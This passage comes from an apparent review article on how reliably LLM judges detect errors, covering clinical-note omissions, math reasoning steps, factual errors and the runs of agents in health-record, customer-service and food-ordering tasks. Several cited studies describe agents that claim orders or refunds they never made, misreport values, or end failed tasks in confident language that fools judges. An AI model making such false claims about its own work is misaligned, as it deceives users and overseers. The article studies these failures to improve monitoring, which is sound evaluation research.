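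The strict labeling rule does not seem to explain the rest. A judge could reasonably pass a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake, but GPT-4.1 also did badly when it only had to name the first wrong step, which it found in about 12% of the faulty solutions. Other differences between the tests may matter more, because the errors in *C2-Faith* were planted and its figure comes from checking one step at a time. Still, GPT-4o and o1-mini also did worse on the harder problems within ProcessBench, where all the errors were natural.

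Reasoning errors are therefore not always the easiest to detect. How easy they are to detect depends on whether the judge can redo the step. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions to the Olympiad problems were correct throughout, and as a judge it caught fewer than half of the wrong steps. But it did far better than chance, so a judge can find some errors in a proof that it could not have written.

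## Errors of omission: what is missing from a clinical note

To detect an omission, a judge must first work out what the answer should have contained, whereas a false date or a faulty calculation appears in the answer itself. In the FBI experiments, GPT-4-Turbo often failed to notice when facts had been removed, and judges of mathematical solutions overlooked many missing steps, but neither study examined omissions in much detail.

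Fox and colleagues studied omissions in clinical notes. Some doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note. In three published audits of such notes, omissions made up 54–86% of all errors. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works for Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and the study recommends a method the team designed. The team released its test notes, prompts and most of the judges' verdicts, so others can check the main results.

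### Making notes with a known gap

The test required complete notes and versions that lacked one known fact. The researchers had a language model compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, which were acted or simulated. It found at least one important difference in every note, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Missing facts were the most common kind. If these notes had been treated as complete, a judge that correctly noticed the gaps would have appeared to raise false alarms. However, the model applied a strict standard, and the notes in the collection with the higher average were brief by design.

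The team therefore worked from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note, and models then ran three checks for mistakes in the list. The team tested this step on consultations it had written itself, along with lists of their facts. In the 27 consultations that passed the checks, the model recovered 646 of 650 facts. A model then repaired each clinician's note to match the list, but 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

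The researchers then made a copy of each complete note and introduced one error into it. Removing a fact was harder than expected because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 55 failed the checks, mostly because a trace of the fact remained or the note no longer read naturally. The researchers therefore also included partial omissions, which they graded by how much of the fact remained. The examples in this table are invented.

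| What survives | Pairs | Example: an allergy to penicillin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150 | The note never mentions the allergy |
| A fragment | 86 | The history mentions a rash but not what caused it |
| A restatement | 57 | The history omits the allergy, but the plan says "avoid penicillin (allergic)" |

The full set has 500 pairs. The main tests used 495 of them, made up of these 293 omissions and 202 commissions (added or altered statements).

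### Good at pairs, poor at single notes

Fox and colleagues tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT-family model, which answered without reasoning first. The designs differed in whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also looked for missing information, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. Paired scores were 0.79–0.94 for commissions and 0.50–0.63 for omissions, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows the four designs that judged each note eight times.

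| What the judge checked, and its answer | Paired score, commissions | Paired score, omissions | Notes with omissions flagged | Complete notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no | 0.90 | 0.51 | 10% | 7% |
| Support and completeness, yes or no | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42% | 32% |
| Support only, score | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2% | 2% |
| Support and completeness, score | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8% | 7% |

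The 0.63 in the last row suggests that the judge can detect omissions, but only weakly. On single notes, however, it flagged 8% of those with an omission and 7% of the complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two results are compatible because the notes in a pair are identical except for one fact, while single notes also differ in length, style and the complexity of the consultation, which can all affect the score. Suppose a judge gives one complete note 8.8 and its flawed version 8.6, and gives another complete note 8.2 and its flawed version 8.0. It ranks both pairs correctly, for a paired score of 1. But any threshold that flags the flawed note at 8.6 also flags the complete note at 8.2, because scores differ more between consultations than between the two notes in a pair.

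The judge did much better on errors present in the text. On the physician-labeled clinical texts described earlier, which contain no omissions, the design in the last row caught 51% of the errors with 10% false alarms.

A Gemini model also did better on single notes. It flagged 20% of the notes with omissions and 2% of the complete ones when asked once for a score covering both support and completeness. Its reasoning could not be switched off completely, so either the model or the reasoning may explain the improvement. Its paired score was still lower for omissions (0.68) than for commissions (0.96).

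### Nothing for attention to find

Models also struggle to detect omissions outside medicine. Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, gave 14 models two versions of a poem, a list of numbers or a set of code changes. About a tenth of the lines were missing from the second version, and the models had to list them. A simple program could do this perfectly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code changes.

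For comparison, the researchers inserted text from Harry Potter into the poems and code changes instead of deleting lines from them. The three models they tested found the inserted text with an F1 of about 99 in the poems and at least 86 in the code changes.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier parts of its input. Attention finds relevant positions in the text, but a deleted line has no position in the second version for it to find. To test this, the researchers put a marker reading "missing line" in place of each deleted line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average F1 rose from 67 to 83 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40 to 62.

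These results fit the explanation but don't establish it. The marker shows where each gap is, which would make the task easier whatever makes omissions hard to detect. The insertions may have been easier to detect because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in a poem even without a comparison between the two versions. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. A judge can't rely on markers, because whoever placed them would already have to know what was missing.

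### Remedies that changed little

Fox and colleagues first tried to improve the judges without changing the basic task. Asking the judges about completeness as well as support raised the paired score for omissions by about 0.05 on average, but they also flagged complete notes more often. Asking for a score instead of a yes or no raised the paired score by a similar amount, and the judges flagged both complete and incomplete notes less often.

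Combining eight judgments added about 0.04. With a single judgment, the design that scored support and completeness gave both notes the same score in 63% of the omission pairs and ranked the complete note higher in 27%. With eight judgments, ties fell to 41% and correct rankings rose to 43%. The share of pairs in which the incomplete note ranked higher therefore also rose, from about 10% to 16%.

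Changing the prompt helped Composo's own judge detect more omissions, though it still missed three-quarters of them. The original prompt said that omissions were not errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but adding one to report clinically significant omissions raised the share of flawed notes flagged from 13% to 26%. The false-alarm rate stayed at 12%, above the 10% that the researchers considered acceptable.

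They also used GEPA, a program in which a model rewrites a judge's prompt based on descriptions of the judge's mistakes, and changes that improve the results are kept. The two prompts from the last search changed the paired score by −0.023 and +0.004 on notes held back for a final test, so that search found nothing useful. An earlier search produced a more promising prompt, with instructions to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. But the judge had to answer without reasoning first, so it had little opportunity to follow those instructions.

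### Listing the facts first

The remedy that helped was to ask about each fact separately instead of asking "Is anything missing?" In an invented example, a patient phones about a sore throat that has lasted four days, mentions that penicillin once caused a rash, and has missed two days of work. The doctor thinks the cause is probably a virus and tells the patient to call back if swallowing fluids becomes impossible. The note reads: "Sore throat for four days, probably viral. Call back if unable to swallow fluids."

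One model call lists the facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another checks the list and grades each fact by how much its absence would matter. The judge then looks for each fact in the note.

| Fact in the transcript | Importance | In the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Sore throat for four days | Supporting | Yes |
| Penicillin once caused a rash | Critical | No |
| Missed two days of work | Supporting | No |
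| Probably a virus | Critical | Yes |
| Call back if unable to swallow fluids | Critical | Yes |

The system flags a note only when a critical fact is missing. With this rule, it caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. When missing supporting facts could also trigger a flag, it caught 59% of the notes with omissions but wrongly flagged 36% of the complete ones.

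The second method uses the promising prompt from the earlier GEPA search, but this time allows the judge to reason. In a single call, the judge lists the facts, checks them and scores the note. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. A majority vote over three runs caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Single runs caught 39–41%, with false-alarm rates between 6% and 10%.

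The single-call method costs about $0.05 per note, apparently for one run, compared with $0.45 for the system with separate steps. But it returns only a score, so someone has to reread the whole note to find the problem, while the system with separate steps identifies the missing fact. If one note in ten had an omission like those in the test, about 50% of that system's flags would be correct, compared with 40% for the single-call method.

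### Where the improvement comes from

On a subset of 151 pairs, the researchers added the ingredients separately. These are the paired scores for omissions:

| What the judge did | Paired score |
|---|---|
| Gave one score, without reasoning | 0.57 |
| Also received the list of facts | 0.63 |
| Reasoned at length, without the list | 0.67 |
| Received the list and reasoned at length | 0.70 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each fact, without reasoning | 0.79 |

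Having the list helped, but giving a separate verdict on each fact helped more. Reasoning also helped, although it did not close the gap between omissions and commissions. The second and fourth rows come from single runs, so their exact values are uncertain.

Detection also depends on how the system combines its verdicts. Complete notes contained an average of 95.3% of the listed facts and flawed notes 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes a note's percentage. When the researchers flagged notes whose percentage fell below a threshold, set to allow 2% false alarms, they caught only 8% of the flawed notes. The rule about critical facts caught 21% using the same verdicts, at the same false-alarm rate.

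One objection is that the remedy resembles the way the researchers built the test, since both start with a list of facts from the transcript, made by the same model. A cruder fact-listing method, with different prompts and a different model, had a paired score of 0.80 on the same pairs, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one particular model or prompt. Clinicians may not consider all these missing facts errors, however.

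A physician on the team reviewed ten notes on which the fact-listing system and a conventional judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the fact-listing system every time. The same physician then graded ten facts that the system had called critical, and judged only one of them critical at first, but six after a second look with more context. All ten seemed clinically important. No clinician outside the team has checked whether the omissions in the test are real documentation failures.

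### Repeated facts and real notes

Neither method reliably detected an omission when the note restated the fact elsewhere. The system with separate steps caught none of these 57 cases, and the single-call method caught four. Excluding these cases, the two methods caught 31% and 44% of the omissions, respectively.

Some of these misses may be reasonable. If the plan in the example said "avoid penicillin because of an earlier rash", a judge looking for the allergy would find it there and accept the note. A doctor who read the whole note would also find it, but one who checked only the history would miss it. In 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full set, the remaining mention was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they did not test this.

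The system with separate steps also needs a second judge to look for false statements. Its score for how many facts the note contains doesn't fall when the note adds something untrue. Its paired score for commissions was only 0.66, compared with 0.98 for the single-call method.

Both methods raised far more false alarms on notes from three commercial scribes. The researchers used 87 notes in which they had confirmed an omission and 174 in which they had confirmed no error. The system with separate steps flagged 52% of the notes with omissions and 22% of the notes without errors, while the single-call method flagged 85% and 44%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed. The single-call method flags notes that score below a cutoff. When the researchers lowered the cutoff, it flagged 32% of the notes with omissions and 5% of those without errors, so developers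 would need to set the cutoff using their own notes.

### Missing findings in radiology reports

A judge that could compare two documents directly also had more trouble with omissions than with false additions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* describes a test in which a model altered radiology reports by adding one to three false findings or removing one to three real ones. A GPT-4.1 mini judge compared each altered report with the original and counted the errors. The rank correlation between its counts and the true numbers, where 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.87–0.91 for false findings and 0.74–0.75 for missing ones.

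No such gap appeared with natural errors. On chest X-ray reports whose errors experts had counted, agreement was between 0.52 and 0.59 for both kinds of error. The planted omissions may have been unusually hard to count. Alternatively, disagreement about what counts as an error may have lowered both figures and hidden a real difference.

### Do people miss omissions too?

Evidence about human reviewers is mixed. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes a 2025 simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13–15 of the physicians failed to correct the errors adequately. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. With only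 four flawed drafts, however, the study could easily have missed a difference.

In a larger experiment, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025, *Critical or Compliant?*) had 800 online workers each read one explanation of a model's moral judgment about an image and a short scenario. The workers reported an error in 39% of the explanations that skipped an important step, compared with 69% of those with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail. They also reported an error in 15.5% of the sound explanations. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, d′ was about 0.7 for omissions and 1.4–1.5 for the other errors.

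Differences between the two studies could explain their results. Physicians may know from experience what a reply to a patient should include, while a reader of a moral argument may fill in a missing step without noticing. Park and colleagues point out that some readers may also have thought the missing steps too obvious to state.

Six models that checked the same explanations also detected omissions least often, catching 30–68% of them, compared with 70–94% of the contradictions and 50–88% of the invented details.

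For these explanations, unlike for the clinical notes, the wording of the prompt made a large difference. With a general request to find errors, models caught 31% of the omissions. A prompt that described the possible types of error raised this to 79%, with false alarms unchanged at 20%. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions caught 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations. The d′ values were about 0.3, 1.6 and 1.3, so describing the error types made the models better at recognizing omissions, while the more targeted prompt mostly made them more likely to report one. An explanation of a few steps may contain enough context for a judge to notice a gap once the prompt describes what to look for, whereas a clinical note has to be compared with a whole consultation.

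## Wrong actions by agents: health records and food orders

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over several steps by using software tools, such as a database search or an order form. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that an agent's success depends on its procedure and on the state of outside systems as well as on its reply, so checking the reply alone is not enough. For example, a hospital agent's reply, "I have ordered the potassium supplement," may be true even though the agent never looked up the patient's potassium level, or looked up someone else's.

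The record of a run contains the request, the agent's actions, their results and the final reply. An error can lie in any of these or in a mismatch between them, and its effects may appear only later. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites 1,794 runs by coding agents in which the first error typically occurred early and its effects appeared much later.

An action can also be unproductive without being wrong. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs. The labels included a middle category for reasonable steps that achieved little, such as opening a valid web address that returned an error. The models tested as judges leaned towards calling steps correct and had trouble telling these exploratory steps from mistakes.

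### Planting one fault in each run

Ghafouri's study of clinical agents, mentioned earlier for its use of the flag-rate difference, tests judges on a simulated health-record system with data from 100 anonymized patients. The agents' tasks included finding test results and ordering medication. Ghafouri collected 193 correct runs, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts. To count as correct, a run had to pass the grader supplied with the tasks and a stricter program that checked individual steps. Ghafouri then made 416 copies of these runs and planted one fault in each, using eight types of fault in total.

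Six open-weight models judged the runs. The table shows their average results when they were told to check each step. In each row, the judges saw everything from the row above plus additional information.

| What the judge saw | Flag-rate difference, final answer unchanged by the fault | Flag-rate difference, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
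| + the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| + the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

A judge that saw only the task and the final answer could not detect a fault that left the answer unchanged, because its input was the same with and without the fault. Such judges did no better when the fault changed the answer, because without the patient's record, a wrong potassium level, for example, looks as plausible as the right one.

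The agent's actions alone can show some faults, such as an implausible dose, but checking whether a test result justified the order also requires the system's responses. Including those responses raised the flag-rate difference and cut false alarms from 39% to 7%.

The judge's instructions mattered less here: changing them while keeping the information the same moved the flag-rate difference by at most 0.10. They had a larger effect in *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), whose design Ghafouri adapted. That study planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer-support agent and used a 14-billion-parameter model as the judge. For faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step had a flag-rate difference of 1.00 when told to check each step, but 0.69 when asked only about the reply.

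Both versions of the judge caught every refund that the agent issued without the required check or for the wrong amount. The version that was asked about the reply missed subtler faults, such as the agent fetching the order a second time instead of reading the refund policy.

### Which faults the judges caught

The next table gives the share of faulty health-record runs that the judges flagged when they saw everything, including the agent's reasoning. The checker in the last column is the program that Ghafouri used to select the correct runs.

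| Fault | Runs | Average judge | Majority of the six judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99% | 100% | 30% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Required lab check skipped | 38 | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% | 90% | 100% |
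| Lab result ignored | 60 | 78% | 85% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49% | 35% | 70% |

The flag-rate difference was 0.83–0.93 for the first four types and 0.45–0.74 for the other four, which involve missing steps or misused evidence. Skipped lab checks belong to the harder group even though the judges flagged 95% of them. Their difference was at most 0.74, so the judges must also have flagged at least 21% of the correct versions of those runs. The orders themselves apparently prompted some of the flags, whether or not the agent had done the check, so recall alone overstates how well the judges detected skipped checks.

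The best individual judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, had an overall flag-rate difference of 0.81. Combining all six judges raised this only to about 0.85, because they mostly missed the same faults. MedGemma 27B, a version of Gemma 3 trained on medical material, scored 0.73. It missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, and no other judge missed any.

Ghafouri reports that larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. In the gpt-oss family, the difference seems to be mostly that the larger model has a lower threshold for flagging a run. It flagged 96% of faulty runs and 14% of correct ones, while the smaller model flagged 71% and 1%. By the signal detection formulas given earlier, d′ is between 2.8 and 2.9 for both, but the smaller model's d′ is a rough estimate because its 1% represents only about two runs.

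### Why misreported values were hardest

An agent can misreport a value that the records system returned even when all its actions are correct. Judges that saw only the actions had nothing to compare the value with, so their flag-rate difference for this fault was about zero. Adding the system's responses raised the difference by 0.64, and then adding the agent's reasoning lowered it by 0.18, to 0.45.

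Even when judges can see the evidence, they may focus on whether the agent followed the procedure and overlook what it told the user. Mohammadi found a similar weakness after adding an invented promise to the support agent's reply. In one run, the agent claimed to have cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the tool results. The judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure and passed the run. Over 50 such runs, the flag-rate difference was only 0.18. The judge caught an invented apology with a voucher all eight times it appeared, but caught the other three invented sentences only once in 42 runs.

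Some of Ghafouri's judges identified the wrong value but still called the run safe. Ghafouri read 40 explanations for safe verdicts, and nine of the explanations mentioned that the value contradicted the record. The judges in the FBI experiments also identified some errors without lowering the score.

Ghafouri did not test why the agent's reasoning made these faults harder to catch. One likely reason is that judges tend to believe it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) examined judges' mistakes on runs by agents that use websites. In one run, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote in its reasoning that this was the requested one. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In a health-record run, an agent that treats the wrong value as settled in its reasoning could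 mislead a judge in the same way. In the tests of long reasoning chains described earlier, plausible-looking reasoning also swayed judges.

### What the rule-based checker added

The checker is an ordinary program with rules about patient identity, doses, required lab checks, reported values and whether the agent placed the orders it claimed. It caught 71% of the planted faults, compared with 87% for a majority of the judges. Together they caught 97%, because they missed different faults. The checker caught every skipped lab check, every order that an agent reported but never placed, and twice as many misreported values as the majority of judges. It could not detect a valid code for the wrong test, which the judges nearly always caught.

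These figures probably overstate the checker's accuracy. It raised no false alarms on the correct runs because Ghafouri had selected only runs that passed it. Its rules and the planted faults also came from the same study, so it may do worse on faults that nobody anticipated.

The grader supplied with the tasks caught 91% of the faults, but it needs reference answers and accepted all 38 runs with a skipped lab check. Agents sometimes make this mistake by themselves. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted, the checker flagged nine in which the agent correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified that decision.

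Ghafouri gives no results for judges on these natural errors. The tasks were also short, with at most eight rounds of actions. Two other studies suggest that natural errors would be harder to detect. Mohammadi's judge flagged 44 of 50 runs with a planted early stop, in which the agent quit before finishing. When a model controlled the support agent, the judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that stopped early. In the other seven, the agent ended with a reply that sounded like a solution.

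Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied this problem on a larger scale, using customer-service runs in which agents made false claims, such as having issued a refund that was not in the database. Such claims made up almost half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks. Five judges, tested with various prompts, distinguished these runs from successful ones with an area under the curve of at most 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Telling the judges exactly what the task required did not help. They gave more credit to runs that ended in confident language, whether or not the task had succeeded.

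Advani trained a simple classifier on word frequencies in labeled runs, and it scored 0.83. But the classifier depended on the vocabulary of a particular business, and its score fell to about 0.67 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. The judges in this test date from 2024 and 2025.

### A quality gate that did not read the scores

A judge can also detect an error that the surrounding system never reports. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) describe a case at their company, Lumivate, whose agent takes food and drink orders in natural language. They tested the version for a Singapore coffee brand on generated conversations in English and Mandarin, most with five to nine customer messages.

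A language model scored each conversation as pass or fail for intent, brand voice and personalization, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation counted as a failure. People then reviewed the transcripts to find what the system had missed.

In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the researchers credit the gate with catching two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate caught none. These samples are small, so the catch rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first rate runs from 6% to 55%, and the upper limit for the second is 14%.

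The batches also seem to overlap, since the first covers conversations 166 to 196 and the second covers 166 to 265. The gate failed no conversation in the second batch, so the two problems attributed to the gate in the first batch may have come from the judge's scores, which the system logs separately.

The gate caught so little because it never used the judge's scores. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond or broke one of a few fixed rules. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed all 220.

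The judge's rubric, its list of scoring categories, also had no category for 15 of the 30 recurring problems the reviewers identified. These 15 involved keeping track of the order, respecting limits such as the need for confirmation, recovering from a misunderstanding, and safety. According to a keyword search, 114 of the judge's 125 notes described a problem with the cart or the confirmation step, but the judge recorded 113 of these under "brand voice". A developer would therefore have seen a long list of complaints about tone, even if someone had connected the scores to the gate.

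Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often recognized the defects and that the system discarded its observations. The notes are weaker evidence of detection than this suggests, because nobody reports how many of the 125 notes were correct. Two annotators read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output and found defects in 15 and 9 of them. The figures imply that at least one annotator found a defect in only 16 conversations (20%). The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. If the two sets were similar, at most about a third of the conversations with notes contained a defect that these annotators would have found. The annotators missed some defects, but a gate that failed every conversation with a note could still raise many false alarms.

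The researchers propose adding the missing categories and letting them trigger the gate, but they did not test this. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, works similarly. Its judge receives a checklist for each task, and one failed item, however minor, makes the judge's overall verdict a fail. No failure the judge finds can then be left out of the result, but false alarms accumulate as the checklist gets longer.

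### Errors that span several turns

Some of the ordering agent's errors are visible in a single reply, while others can be found only by comparing several turns. One customer asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it contains and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally says, "just confirm my order". To evaluate the agent's next action, a judge has to know which order the customer means. Another customer mentions a dairy allergy just before confirming, so the judge has to check the items already in the cart against the allergy.

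Zhang and colleagues rate how often the judge catches different problems:

| Problem | What the judge must look at | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One reply | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One reply | Medium |
| Wrong price | One reply and the cart | Low |
| Wrong items in the cart | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without confirmation, or a confirmation ignored | Several turns | Very low |
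| "My order" linked to the wrong proposal | The whole conversation | Almost none |

The study concludes that judges are much worse at detecting errors that span several turns. However, it gives no counts to support its ratings, and the ratings conflict with the judge's notes. Detection of confirmation problems is rated "very low", yet these problems account for 105 of the judge's 125 notes. The low rating may therefore mainly describe what the gate reported. The study gives good evidence that the system failed to report these errors, but little evidence about how well the judge could detect them. It also covers only one agent from one company, and the test conversations deliberately included many situations that lead to errors over several turns.

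Research on coding agents provides better evidence that scattered errors are hard for judges. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), three annotators and three judges assessed the same 200 runs. The judges agreed closely with the annotators on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had misused files. They had more difficulty deciding whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking every action through a long log and working out the combined effect.

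### Checking one requirement at a time

A judge with a precise requirement to check has an easier task than the ordering agent's judge, which had three vague categories. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* with a benchmark, RuVerBench. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one requirement with either a research report or the full record of a coding agent's run, and the judge decides whether the work meets the requirement. The reports average about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the coding records about 49,000. The violations are natural errors, and two groups of people labeled every item.

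The table shows balanced accuracy, in percent, for people and five of the 18 judges.

| | Research reports | Coding runs |
|---|---|---|
| People (average of both groups) | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |

The best judges were about as accurate as people. On coding runs, GPT-5.4 matched the final labels more closely than one of the two human groups, which scored 86.2. The judges did this well partly because the researchers had removed any requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify.

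Every judge in the table did worse on coding runs, and the smallest judge's performance dropped the most. A coding run contains failed attempts, repairs and tool results, and the evidence for one requirement may be spread throughout the run. For example, one rule required the agent to read a file before editing it. The agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted this, apparently because the agent already had the file's contents.

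Peng and colleagues found that judges did worst on requirements about tool use and on the rules of the system or project. But the scores for individual categories are uncertain. Only 145 of the 843 coding items are violations, and the tool-use category has about 90 items. If violations are as common there as in the full set, the category contains about 16, and missing one more would lower a judge's score by about 3 points.

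Some judges accepted work that met a requirement only partly, and others added conditions that the requirement did not contain. Peng and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as strict on coding runs, where it often treated optional steps as required. They describe Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 as more permissive on those runs. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became permissive and Claude became strict, so a judge that is strict on one kind of work may not be strict on another.

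These three judges also made mostly different mistakes, with an average overlap of about 21% on coding runs and 16% on research reports. Combining them might therefore help more than combining Ghafouri's six judges did, though Peng and colleagues did not test this.

Checking requirements one by one takes a lot of compute, because the judge has to read the whole run each time. Peng and colleagues tried putting several requirements in one call, using a fifth of the benchmark. This made little consistent difference for research reports, but for coding runs, putting five requirements in each call lowered Kimi K2.6's balanced accuracy by about 20 points and GLM-5.1's by about 35. The size of these drops is uncertain because the subset contains few violations, but every model tested did worse with four or five requirements per call.

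Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict usually helped a little, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. But for GPT-OSS-120B on coding runs, balanced accuracy was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one. The model was right more often than not on about 80% of the requirements, and voting raised its accuracy on those to nearly 100%. It was usually wrong on the rest, where its accuracy fell from about 10% with one vote to zero with nine.

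## Why some errors are harder to detect than others

Judges have to make a different comparison to detect each kind of error, and they need different help with each. The table gives one of the most informative results for each kind.

| Error | What the judge must check against | Evidence on detection | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction violation | The prompt | Gemini 3 Pro caught about 60% of broken constraints and wrongly flagged 5% of the others | A list of constraints, and reasoning before the verdict |
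| Context unfaithfulness | The source | Balanced accuracy was 0.57–0.59 without the source and 0.78–0.80 with it | Supplying the source |
| Factual error | Memory, a search or a reference answer | GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on others | A correct reference answer (0.59 and 0.81), or retrieval |
| Reasoning error | The earlier steps | On Olympiad-level problems, GPT-5 flagged 79% of wrong steps and 6% of correct ones | A model that reasons at length before answering |
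| Omission | Everything the answer should contain | The paired score was 0.63, compared with 0.94 for commissions | A separate verdict on each fact in a list (0.57 to 0.79 on a subset) |
| Wrong action by an agent | The full record of the run | The flag-rate difference was about 0 with only the final answer, and 0.68–0.81 with the actions and the system's responses | The full record, plus a rule-based checker |

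The third column mixes several measures, and its results don't rank the errors by difficulty because the judges and tests also differed. The best balanced accuracies are about 0.65 for omissions, even with the best remedy, 0.78 for instruction violations, 0.80 for unfaithful claims, 0.87 for reasoning errors and 0.84–0.91 for agents' actions. The judges that scored 0.84–0.91 on agents' actions were open models looking for planted faults in short tasks. Gemini 3 Pro is probably a much stronger model, but it scored lower on instruction violations that occurred naturally. Experiments that change one thing at a time give better evidence of why some errors are hard to detect.

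### The judge lacks the evidence

If judges miss errors because they lack evidence, even a capable judge should do little better than chance without the document or record that settles the matter, and much better with it. This happened with unfaithful answers and agents' actions. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, found the same for factual errors. They took true statements from a fact-checking dataset, put a wrong number or name in some of them, and had three small open models vote on each statement. Without evidence, the majority accepted 43% of the statements with a wrong number and rejected 42% of the true ones. When the judges had the evidence for the original statements, the majority made no mistakes.

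That comparison was easy because the evidence directly contradicted the altered detail. Poor evidence helped less in a test with scientific claims, where a simple keyword search found a relevant sentence for only 44% of the false claims. When the panel used the search results to recheck the claims it had accepted, its acceptance rate fell from 21% to 2% for false claims, but also from 60% to 33% for true ones.

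Giving judges a reference can also make some errors harder to detect. Zhou and Lin tested claims that contradict themselves, which a judge can reject without knowing any facts. A majority of the judges accepted 1% of these claims without a reference and 14% with one. The judges seem to have compared each claim with the reference and overlooked the contradiction within the claim. Overall, balanced accuracy still rose from about 0.77 to 0.93 with the reference, because the judges stopped rejecting true claims.

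Extra context helps only if it is relevant to the error. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, one of the decision models described earlier, on ten kinds of failure and varied the context it was given. Information that a monitoring system might realistically have, such as the answering model's instructions, clearly improved detection on only one of seven benchmarks. In a test of privacy violations, adding a list of the secrets to protect raised the area under the curve from 0.79 to 0.95. But the list was part of the definition of the error, because only leaks of listed secrets counted as violations.

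Judges that had the whole transcript still overlooked omissions in clinical notes, and judges also miss instruction violations when the prompt is in view, so missing evidence can't explain either failure.

### The judge lacks the knowledge or shares the writer's mistake

If this explanation is right, a judge should do well on questions it could answer itself, and a second judge should help only if its gaps differ from those of the model that wrote the answer. Both predictions held for factual errors in the tests with expert references and self-consistent errors. The explanation also fits reasoning errors, because judges did worse as the mathematics got harder.

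More capable models do not necessarily catch more factual errors. Zhou and Lin repeated their test of scientific claims with much larger judges (27 to 72 billion parameters). The majority of these judges accepted 44 of the 190 false claims, compared with about 40 for the small judges. The large judges were better at recognizing true claims, since the published figures imply that they rejected only 27% of those, while the small judges rejected 40%. When given the abstracts of the relevant papers, the large judges accepted only two false claims.

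Judges sometimes miss errors that they have the knowledge to detect. A judge can tell that an agent misreported a potassium level by comparing two numbers in the record, but the judges in the health-record study caught only about half of such errors. The judges of clinical notes often noticed that a fact was missing once they had to look for that specific fact.

### There is nothing on the page to point at

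Omissions may be hard to detect because they leave nothing in the answer to check. If so, judges should miss them even when they have all the evidence, and should do better when something marks the gap or identifies the missing item. The studies of clinical notes and of poems with deleted lines support both predictions.

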